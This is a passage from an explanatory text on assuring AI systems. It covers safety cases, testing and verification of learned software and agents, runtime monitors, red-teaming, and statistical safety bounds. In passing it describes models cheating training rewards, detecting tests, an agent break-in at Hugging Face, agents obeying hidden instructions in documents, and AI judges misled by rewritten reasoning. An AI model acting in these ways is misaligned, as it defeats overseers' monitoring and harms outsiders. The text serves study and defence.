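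The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. They may be right, but the fall from 58 to 41 is weaker evidence than it appears. The team changed the indicators, scored several companies for the first time and, according to the index's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised the bar for several indicators. The new companies don't explain the whole fall, because six companies that were in both editions lost between 2 and 37 points. It is hard to tell how much of those six companies' losses came from stricter scoring and how much from real secrecy. The clearest evidence of secrecy is that AI21 Labs, although among the top scorers, disclosed how much computing power it had used in training in 2024 but not in 2025.

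None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model may get a high score only because it has already seen the questions, and an outsider relying on that score can't tell whether this happened.

A high score on the index doesn't show that a model is good, because a company could earn the points by publishing a full account of a terrible product. The index also partly measures effort, since companies that wrote their own reports and engaged with the index team scored considerably higher.

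*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) extends this work to agents. It covers 30 widely used products under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation and safety. Its compilers complained that basic questions, such as who develops the most important agents and in which fields people use them, had no clear answers. The heading on autonomy and control has no equivalent in an ordinary model card. A buyer of an agent needs to know which accounts and tools it can use and when it must wait for approval, and these depend on the product built around the model. Because the compilers chose popular products, the index is little help with the specialised agent that a single benefits office might buy.

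### Stated controls, operating controls and evidence

Technical files and vendor contracts often contain some version of the sentence "outputs are subject to human review". An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, uses this sentence to distinguish three things that people call a control.

The sentence is a stated control, which sets an expectation that a court may enforce. An operating control is the arrangement that makes the review happen, in which a particular person has the information, time and authority to reject an output. Evidence of operation is the record that this person reviewed outputs over some period. Auditors have long made similar distinctions when examining a company's accounts.

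For the triage tool, the stated control might become an operating control as follows. The nurse examines each patient and enters her own judgment of urgency before the screen shows the tool's suggestion. If the two differ, she decides, and she can overrule the tool without anyone's permission. She sees no more than eight patients an hour, and the tool is off when she is away. An inspector could notice if any part of this procedure failed.

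The evidence would come from the log. Suppose that over 4,000 visits the nurses followed every one of the tool's suggestions. If the tool performs as it did in the test, about 200 of those patients were urgent and the tool missed about 20 of them. It also flagged about 380 patients who weren't urgent. The nurses would then have accepted about 400 wrong suggestions, and the hospital should conclude that the review isn't working, regardless of what is in the technical file. A reasonable number of overrides would be more encouraging, but the hospital would still have to check a sample of them, because a nurse can also overrule the tool when it is right.

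The Mondaq article breaks an operating control into eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Timing matters because a person who reviews a message after an agent has sent it may find a mistake but can't prevent it. Less serious uses need less proof, according to the article, so nobody has to keep a detailed review record for every email an AI system helped write.

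A rule that OpenAI adopted in 2026 specifies several of these elements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated monitors watch the company's models during certain training and testing. When a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule is more definite than "subject to human review" because it specifies what triggers the review, how long it may last and what happens if the reviewers remain unsure. For anyone outside the company, though, it is still a stated control, since only records of actual alerts and pauses could show that the teams follow it.

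European regulators have anticipated that companies will rely too heavily on claims of human review. In draft guidelines from May 2026, summarised by Data Protection Report, the European Commission wrote that a provider can't make a high-risk system count as low-risk merely by requiring human involvement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out what the overseer must be able to do.

### How an assurance case works

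A hospital might have a good model card, a full log and a technical file for a triage tool, and still not know whether they justify using it. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

The author begins with a top claim, which should be specific enough to be false. For the triage tool, it might be: "If nurses at Hospital C use version 2.1 for adults who walk in, they will overlook fewer urgent patients than they do now." Suppose Hospital C sees 600 such patients a year and its nurses, without the tool, overlook 90 of them.

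Next, the author breaks the top claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. Inexperienced authors leave out the next step, which is to write down the doubts that, if justified, would defeat each sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags enough of the urgent patients | It flagged 540 of 600 at Hospitals A and B | Hospital C has older patients, and the tool does worse on people over 80 |
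| Nurses catch enough of the patients whom the tool misses | Every nurse has completed a training course | Nurses may look less closely once the tool has passed a patient |
| Doctors can respond to the extra alerts | The rota has enough doctors for the expected four or five alerts a day | Alerts may cluster on evenings when one doctor is on duty |
| The hospital runs the version that the developer tested | The installation record gives version 2.1 | The vendor can update the tool remotely |

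The first doubt is serious. If half of Hospital C's 600 urgent patients are over 80, the tool should flag about 210 of the 300 over 80 and 285 of the other 300. It would miss 105 urgent patients a year, more than the 90 the nurses miss without it. Even if the nurses act on every flag, they must also catch at least 16 of the 105 patients the tool misses for the top claim to hold.

They might well do so. If they examined those patients as carefully as they do today and found them no harder than others, they would catch about 89. But patients the tool gets wrong may also be hard for nurses, and nurses who trusted the tool completely would catch none. The hospital's only evidence is that the nurses attended a course, which is very weak evidence. It should run a trial in which nurses assess realistic cases while seeing the tool's suggestions, including some where the tool is wrong.

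This gap came to light because making the argument required someone to explain how a 90 percent result was supposed to lead to fewer overlooked patients at this hospital. The model card reports that result correctly, but nobody would have discovered the gap by reading it.

A reader can also doubt whether the sub-claims are enough to establish the top claim. All four sub-claims might be true while the nurses lose practice in judging urgency without the tool, and so overlook far more patients whenever it breaks down. The author would have to add a fifth sub-claim about breakdowns, with its own evidence.

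### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod fleet over the previous few years.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the work as a formality. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as finished.

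Haddon-Cave thought the trouble went beyond one aircraft. Military safety cases had become long and bureaucratic. People wrote them to satisfy a requirement, and the crews and engineers who ran the risks rarely used them. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger, and have the people who operate the equipment write them as far as possible.

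This criticism counts against the view that more documentation is always better. Each extra page takes time to write and makes readers less likely to find the information that matters. A hospital that can pay for either a 200-page safety case or a two-week trial with its nurses should usually choose the trial and write it up in ten pages.

Independent review, which defenders of safety cases recommend, can also fail, as it did with the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave found that the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, had given its approval without reading BAE Systems' reports. An independent reviewer is worth having only if she examines the evidence herself and can refuse approval without losing her next contract.

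Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, raised a different objection in 2011. She argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a method on a similar idea, in which users list the reasons to doubt each claim and become more confident only as they rule those reasons out. At Hospital C, someone would have the job of searching the records for urgent patients whom both the tool and the nurse had missed, and finding some would count as doing the job well.

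This is a good reply to Leveson's objection, but it works only for doubts that somebody thinks of. Reviewers of a new kind of system have fewer past accidents to learn from than aircraft reviewers do, so they will probably miss more.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

The leading AI companies have taken up safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to deploy in a given way. Anthropic has published sketches of possible safety cases and notes that a complete one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It writes that a safety case would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

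That claim is much harder to support than the one about Hospital C, because the hospital can count overlooked patients, while a developer hopes there will never be a catastrophe to count. The intended use is also less clear. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, but millions of people use a general-purpose model in contexts that its developer never chose.

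In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea before deployment. It argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. OpenAI no longer waits for deployment because its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that an agent that can reach the internet can harm outsiders before it is released.

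The proposal requires less than its title suggests. OpenAI would require the documentation, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment.

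Much of their content concerns operating controls. OpenAI wants developers to clean up training tasks so that models don't earn rewards by cheating, to attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and to track whether a model can tell it is being tested. It also wants training runs to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. An automatic pause is better than a rule that depends on people to stop the run, because it also works when everyone is asleep.

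IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the argument, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes are a stronger check than a majority vote because one worried reviewer could stop the run. But the reviewers all work for a company that wants the model finished. They have more to lose by asking hard questions than an outside adviser does, and Haddon-Cave found that even an outside adviser could fail to ask them.

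OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI's monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covered, and that tighter security had significantly delayed research. The company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it gathered more evidence about its models' behaviour. A developer that takes such precautions alone may fall behind competitors that don't, which gives OpenAI a reason to want common standards.

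OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, later recommended such standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability level. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce this. To measure capability, they favour combining perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI published its models' scores as a contribution to a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so anyone reading a safety case that relied on them would have to trust the company's figures.

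## Testing, evaluation, verification and validation of learned software

For most systems, the best evidence for an assurance case comes from tests. Engineers call the process of gathering this evidence test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). They developed it for machines and for software that people wrote line by line. It works best when someone can describe in advance what the finished product should do, which developers of learned software often can't do.

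### The conventional sequence

Suppose an aircraft maker wants a light that warns pilots when fuel is low. Its engineers work through five steps, and the output of each step is the input to the next.

| Step | What happens with the fuel light | What the next step receives |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The buyer asks for a light that comes on when less than 30 minutes of fuel remains | A number to test against |
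| Design | Engineers plan a sensor that measures the fuel and a program that divides it by the rate at which the engines burn it | A list of parts and of what each part sends to the others |
| Component test | Engineers give the program figures equal to 29, 30 and 31 minutes | Parts whose behaviour they know |
| Integration test | Engineers connect the parts and find that the sensor reports litres while the program expects kilograms | A complete system in a fixed version, once they have corrected the error |
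| Operational test | Ordinary pilots fly with the light and can't see it in bright sunshine | A finding for the official who decides whether to put it into service |

The program treats all amounts of fuel below the limit alike, so the engineers can expose most mistakes by testing a few values on each side of the limit instead of every possible amount. In the integration test they can concentrate on the connections between parts, because they already know how each part behaves alone. Both shortcuts depend on knowing how the program works.

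The US Air Force groups these tests into two phases, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a report the Air Force requested. Developmental testing covers components, their integration and compliance with the contract, so it is mostly verification. In operational testing, which is mostly validation, representative personnel use the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. A system that fails goes back to developmental testing, while one that passes can enter service. Testing ends once the Air Force declares the system fully operational.

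### What changes when software learns

For learned software such as the pneumonia detector, labelled examples take the place of a written requirement. A reader can notice an error in a written requirement, but it is much harder to notice that the examples include no children, or that the radiologists regularly mislabelled one kind of shadow. Testing on more X-rays labelled by the same radiologists wouldn't reveal the mislabelling, because the program would reproduce their mistakes.

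The tester also has too many possible inputs to cover. Even a tiny picture of 10 by 10 dots, each black or white, has 2^100 versions, or about 10^30. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. The fuel light has many possible inputs too, but engineers can see from its written rule which ones they can treat as equivalent. A learned program has no such rule, so the tester has to guess which X-rays it handles in the same way.

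Updating a model makes its earlier test results less reliable. Retraining the detector on new X-rays changes its adjustable values, so it may begin to fail on images it used to get right. The National Academies regard it as certain that AI models in use will encounter conditions missing from their training data. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring and retraining the models, and testing each new version under both the old conditions and the new ones, for as long as the models are in use.

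AI agents, which use tools to carry out a sequence of actions, add further problems. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) studied agents that would help commanders plan operations and direct their forces. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

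These weaknesses were inferred from how agents work, not from tests. The analysis also used only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The list is therefore a good guide to what could go wrong with a test, but not to how often it does. Seven of the eight assumptions concern the system itself. A later section covers the eighth, that a person can supervise the system.

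### Specifying what the agent will do

Testers assume they can sort a system's behaviour into classes and test an example from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that reassigns military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and, an hour before an attack, moving the unit that screens the main attacking force. A tester who puts both moves in the class "unit reassignments" may examine only the harmless one. She could add a class for moves that leave the main force exposed, but only if she thinks of it. An agent that can combine many units and tools will find moves she hasn't thought of.

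Testers also assume that they know what information the system will receive. But an agent that tracks ships around a naval task group might choose which radars and other sensors to consult. If a tester simulates bad weather and the agent's tracking gets worse, the cause may be the weather or a change in which sensors the agent consulted. To find out, the tester would have to repeat the trial many times, perhaps with the choice of sensors fixed. Agents that read outside documents can also follow instructions hidden in them, and checking a document's format won't detect those instructions.

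The third assumption is that the list of connected systems stays fixed. In a military coalition, another country might connect its own system after the tests are over, bringing different rules on secrecy and the use of force, and a different chain of authority. The old test results don't cover that arrangement. This assumption is probably the easiest of the three to restore, since the coalition could refuse to connect anything it hasn't tested. Testing each new system would take time, though, which may be scarce in a war.

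### Whether the agent stays the same

Engineers who repeat a test of the fuel light expect the same result, but two planning staffs who give an agent the same problem may receive different plans without either staff making a mistake. Small differences grow because each step depends on the one before. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without an error only about 61 percent of the time (0.99^50). Real errors aren't independent, since an early mistake affects later steps, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

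A tester can partly deal with this by counting the whole run as one trial. She would wipe the agent's memory before each trial, restart it from the same point many times, and report how much the results vary. This would show users how unpredictable the agent is, though it would not make the agent more predictable.

Wiping the memory creates another problem, because testers also assume that evidence stays valid until someone changes the system. The naval agent might keep its conclusions from one watch to the next and present them to the new officer alongside actual observations, without distinguishing the two. After a month it may behave differently from the agent that passed the test, but the usual procedure doesn't require a new test because the software version is the same.

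The navy can't clear its agent's memory every morning, because the agent's job is to keep a continuous picture. A benefits office, however, could start its agent with an empty memory for each claim and lose very little, so this assumption doesn't have to fail everywhere.

Testers also need the system's objective to stay fixed, or they have no standard to judge it by. Consider an agent that turns a commander's aims into priorities for lower-ranking units. It might change those priorities because new intelligence has arrived, which is what the commander wants, or because it has misread her intent. The new priorities could look the same either way. In a trial, a tester who controls the intelligence could check whether the priorities change only when they should, but nobody controls the intelligence in real operations. Richard and colleagues also found no accepted measure of this kind of drift.

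### Whether the parts predict the whole

The last of the seven assumptions is that you can learn a lot about the whole by testing the parts. Suppose one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans reconnaissance, while a fourth combines their work. Each of the three plans may be sound on its own, but together they may require the same units to be in different places at the same time. No test of a single agent would find this fault, because it doesn't exist until the plans are combined.

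The connection between a fuel light's sensor and its program follows a written specification, so engineers can test it. AI agents, by contrast, often communicate in ordinary sentences that one agent writes while the system is running and another interprets. A mistake can also seem more credible each time one agent repeats it to the next.

The number of tests needed to cover a whole assembly of agents grows quickly. Ten agents with three possible configurations each can be combined in 3^10, or 59,049, ways. The results may also be hard to interpret. Richard and colleagues cite research in which seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. A tester who saw such an effect could not tell whether it came from the design or from chance.

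### The US Air Force's readiness

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reported that the US Air Force had 75 years of experience in testing aircraft but very little in testing AI. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing, buying and maintaining AI and had mostly improvised, although the projects that the committee reviewed generally followed sound commercial practice. Its AI work had concentrated on image recognition and language processing and had not fully addressed how to test whole systems. The committee concluded that the Air Force could not yet successfully incorporate AI.

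The committee wrote that the basic principles of systems engineering apply equally to AI, but that testing has to continue throughout a system's life. It also recommended that the Air Force put a general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing, because nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs had enough authority to change it across the whole organisation.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* offers some evidence of progress, showing students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School taking the school's first course on testing AI. But it also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saying that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI. He expects updates to arrive within hours or days and suggests that individual combat units may need their own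 qualified testers. This is one well-placed person's opinion, so we can't infer from it how many of the committee's recommendations the Air Force has carried out.

Testing has meanwhile become harder. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing, but Richard and colleagues doubt that published methods could support broad claims about such a system. Their doubt suggests that the technology has advanced faster than the public methods for testing it.

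More testing isn't always the right remedy. Josh Wallin, who wrote a report on military AI testing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, worries that the Pentagon will apply one slow process to everything. He points out that AI for personnel administration needs very different tests from AI for a weapon.

### Formal verification

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification, which means proving a fact about a program instead of relying on a sample of tests, on neural networks, the type of learned program behind most current AI. A typical proof covers every input within a stated range, including those nobody would have thought to try.

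Many networks consist of units that add up their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a network might have two such units and one input, *x*, between 1 and 2. Unit A computes *x* − 1, unit B computes 2 − *x*, and the network adds their outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5.

A quick method bounds each unit separately. Neither can output more than 1, so the total can't be more than 2, which is true but doesn't prove the claim. An exact method considers the units together. Both stay at or above zero over the whole range, so the total is (*x* − 1) + (2 − *x*), which is always 1, and this proves the claim. But an exact method may have to check every combination of positive and zero units, and the number of combinations doubles with each added unit.

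The best-known early success is *Reluplex* (2017), in which Guy Katz and colleagues examined small networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had about 13,000 adjustable values and 300 units. Each unit could be on or off, giving 2^300 combinations, more than 10^90. Their program ruled out most of these without checking each one. They proved, for example, that certain networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input that violated another desired property.

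Later tools can handle some image networks with millions of adjustable values, but they usually prove only the more modest claim that very small changes to a particular picture won't change the network's answer. This is useful against someone who tampers with a few pixels, but if the network has mistaken a pedestrian for a lamp post, the proof only establishes that it will make the same mistake on nearly identical pictures.

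The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification has severe difficulties with such models because of their size and because people can't specify what to prove. Even with unlimited computing power, a prover would need a mathematical definition of the property it is meant to prove, such as what makes a battle plan sensible.

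Zheng and colleagues add that a proof about a model gives practical assurance only if someone connects it to what the whole system must do. A proof about a collision-avoidance network assumes that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly. If they don't, the network may behave exactly as proven and still give the wrong output for the aircraft's actual position.

### Scenario and stress testing

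Developers of self-driving cars can't test every situation on the road, so they first declare the conditions in which a car should work, such as kinds of road, weather and speeds. They then choose test scenarios within those conditions. If they declare 10 conditions with four possible values each, there are 4^10 combinations, or about a million. A few dozen well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of values, though they might miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values coincide.

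Stress testing focuses on cases at and beyond the limits of the declared conditions. For the pneumonia detector, a tester might use blurred X-rays, X-rays of patients with metal implants and X-rays from an old machine.

Both methods require someone to describe the relevant conditions. Richard and colleagues think this is much harder in war than on the road, because an enemy will try to create situations that the testers left out. Peaceful work can be unpredictable too. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the asteroid Bennu, which turned out to be so rocky that the OSIRIS-REx mission had to replace its planned method of navigating to the surface.

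Simulated scenarios can also leave out the people who will operate the system. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built an AI pilot that easily beat a human in simulated dogfights. Wallin says that when the agency put it in a real plane with test pilots on board, they kept switching it off, often because of the same unusual manoeuvres that had impressed people in the simulator. He concludes that developers should involve operators well before the operational test.

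When testing an agent, the tester must also check whether any of its steps broke a rule. Some rules are easy to check automatically, such as "confirm the claimant's identity before changing her bank details". For the rest, testers increasingly use another AI model to grade the record of the run. Richard and colleagues cite a comparison in which no such judge did well on every type of task. In another experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90 percent. An AI judge can help a tester decide which runs to read first, but she shouldn't certify a system on its grades alone.

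### Runtime assurance

If engineers can't prove that a learned controller is safe, they can build a system that takes control away from it. Zheng and colleagues describe one such system, called Simplex. The learned controller does the normal work until a monitor detects danger, and then a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over.

A drone with a top speed of 10 metres per second, whose simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 10² / (2 × 5), or 10, metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second and switching to that controller takes another tenth, the drone may travel 2 more metres before it brakes. The monitor should therefore trip when an obstacle is 12 metres away, plus some margin for wind and measurement errors. Engineers can check this calculation without understanding the learned controller.

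The protection depends on the quality of the monitor's information. If the drone's camera fails to detect a thin wire, the monitor won't trip. The drone also needs somewhere safe to stop, which is easy for a drone that can hover and harder for a plane that must keep moving. If engineers make the monitor very cautious, the simple controller will do most of the flying, and the learned one will be of little use.

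Engineers can put a similar check between a software agent and its tools. A benefits office could block any change to a claimant's bank details that she hasn't confirmed. Richard and colleagues describe designs in which engineers verify the policy before deployment, so that checking each action is quick. But a rule like this won't stop a permitted action that is wrong, such as rejecting a valid claim. Blocking an action can also cause harm, because a claimant whose payment is blocked may be unable to pay her rent.

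### Red-teaming and general-purpose models

Developers of large general-purpose models rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful or incorrect behaviour. Developers then use the failures to improve safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that red-teaming is no substitute for testing, evaluation, verification and validation when lives depend on the system.

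One argument is that safety evidence has to concern a particular use. Aviation authorities, for example, approve a specific design against specific requirements. Engineers also limit how often a safety function may fail, and the strictest level in common use sets that limit between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the times the function is needed. Red-teamers list the failures they find, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from that list for a use the red-teamers never specified.

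Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of the Israeli military, which has used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza and to guide targeting, despite evidence that such models are inaccurate in Arabic. Even months of red-teaming to see whether the same model will explain how to build a bomb would not measure how often it mistranslates a phone call.

In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) identify the main difficulty with demanding TEVV instead: it requires a deep understanding of the system, which people often lack for general-purpose AI. They classified more than 125 papers on AI evaluation and placed only 10, about 8 percent, under TEVV. The papers weren't a random sample, so this only roughly indicates how little researchers use it.

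The two papers use "TEVV" in somewhat different senses, which accounts for part of their disagreement. Burden and colleagues associate it with formal software verification and guaranteed bounds on behaviour, which usually require knowledge of how a system works. Khlaaf and Myers West include field trials and validation in the intended setting. A hospital can validate a triage tool without knowing how the tool works, provided the hospital can tell afterwards which patients were urgent.

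Red-teaming is still useful because a creative attacker may find a failure that requirements-based tests miss because nobody anticipated it. A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to write requirements for them all, and it would be foolish to ignore real failures in the meantime. The National Academies recommended that the Air Force use red-teaming alongside its other tests.

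Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that this makes red-teaming only a useful addition. If nobody understands a model well enough to test it for choosing targets, that is a reason not to use it for that purpose. This seems right, and Burden and colleagues concede much of it when they write that a failure to find flaws doesn't show that a system is safe. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta also call red-teaming a small part of the necessary tools. They want red teams to examine the whole project, starting with whether it needs AI.

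Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they exclude human performance as a standard for acceptable risk. They reason that AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. That is a good reason not to approve a system merely because its average error rate matches a person's, but a deployer still has to compare the system with the people who do the job now.

Much of the remaining disagreement goes away if the deployer asks testers to support only narrow claims. Richard and colleagues think that testers may be able to do this, once the methods mature, for an agent with a defined role, enforceable limits on its actions and measured variation between runs. They would also set a condition under which the evidence expires and make a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

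A benefits office, for instance, might use a general-purpose model only to copy wages from payslips into a form, and give it no access to payments. The office could compare the model's entries with those of careful clerks on a sample of its own payslips, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. It could also hire a red team to submit forged payslips with hidden instructions. A commander who wants one agent to help run a whole campaign can't narrow the task like this, and wouldn't know how often the agent fails when deciding whether to use it.

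## How much failure-free testing supports a claim about rare failures

If a benefits office tests its payslip-reading model on 500 payslips and finds no mistakes, it can't conclude that the model never makes any. A model that misreads one payslip in 1,000 would have about a 61 percent chance of reading all 500 correctly. But the office can calculate how many error-free trials it would need to rule out a given failure rate, and the same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars and aircraft software.

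### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, and no trial affects another. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* trials in a row all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester chooses the highest *p* she could accept, then makes *n* large enough that a system at that limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

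When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the tester needs about 3/*p* clean trials. For a limit of one failure in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,994.2, so she needs 2,995.

Statisticians describe this as showing the limit with 95 percent confidence, which means that a system with a failure rate above one in 1,000 would fail the test at least 95 percent of the time. This is different from a 95 percent chance that the tested system's rate is below the limit.

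The method suits failures that should almost never happen, such as an AI agent logging in to a claimant's bank account. It isn't useful for the triage tool that missed 60 of 600 urgent patients, because the tester would estimate the failure rate from those results. A limit of one in 1,000 may also be too lax. In an office that decides 200,000 claims a year, an agent with a failure rate just under that limit could still break into accounts almost 200 times a year.

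A test that allows one failure has to be longer. The tester must now count the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05, which gives about 4.74/*p*.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | For a limit of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*p* | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.74/*p* | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/*p* | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 7.75/*p* | about 7,750 |

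She has to choose a row before she starts. If she plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,740 trials, hoping to see no more, a system that fails once in 1,000 trials gets two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. One that fails once in 2,000 trials, half as often as the limit allows, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Even a system that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

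### Miles without a death

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock treated each mile of driving as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could show the same for injuries with 3.9 million injury-free miles, which would take two months.

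Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If self-driving cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they were safer at all. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving before they release a car.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the zero-failure formula, and it hardly matters for the 11 billion miles, because there would be about 100 deaths over that distance. But the objection holds for cars much safer than human drivers. For a 90 percent reduction in deaths, RAND's formula requires only about 70 million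 miles, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would cover that distance without a death nearly half the time. So the minimum is still 275 million miles, however safe the cars are.

### Waymo's record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. In September 2026, it reported on more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. Its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, or 841 fewer, regardless of fault. These figures imply about 185 crashes against an expected 1,025, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

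There is less evidence on serious injuries, but it is still strong. By the end of March, Waymo's safety page showed 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 94 percent, which implies three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. The table above gives 7.75 for three failures, so with 95 percent confidence the cars' underlying average over that distance is below 7.75 crashes. If 50 is the right number for human drivers, that is a reduction of at least 84 percent.

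It isn't yet clear from the record whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The September announcement combines deaths with serious injuries and gives no separate figure for deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, they would be just short of the required distance, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

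The number of miles required also depends on the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The higher rate would lower the zero-death requirement to 214 million miles, which Waymo has passed. But the national rate includes country roads, motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. A fair comparison would use the human death rate on those same streets, and if that rate is lower than the national one, Waymo needs more miles.

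All these figures come from the company, though it also reports its crashes to federal safety authorities. The newest large peer-reviewed analysis, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction in the analysis was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that Kusano and colleagues found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found an 80 percent lower rate of injury crashes, so the advantage hasn't shrunk as the service has grown.

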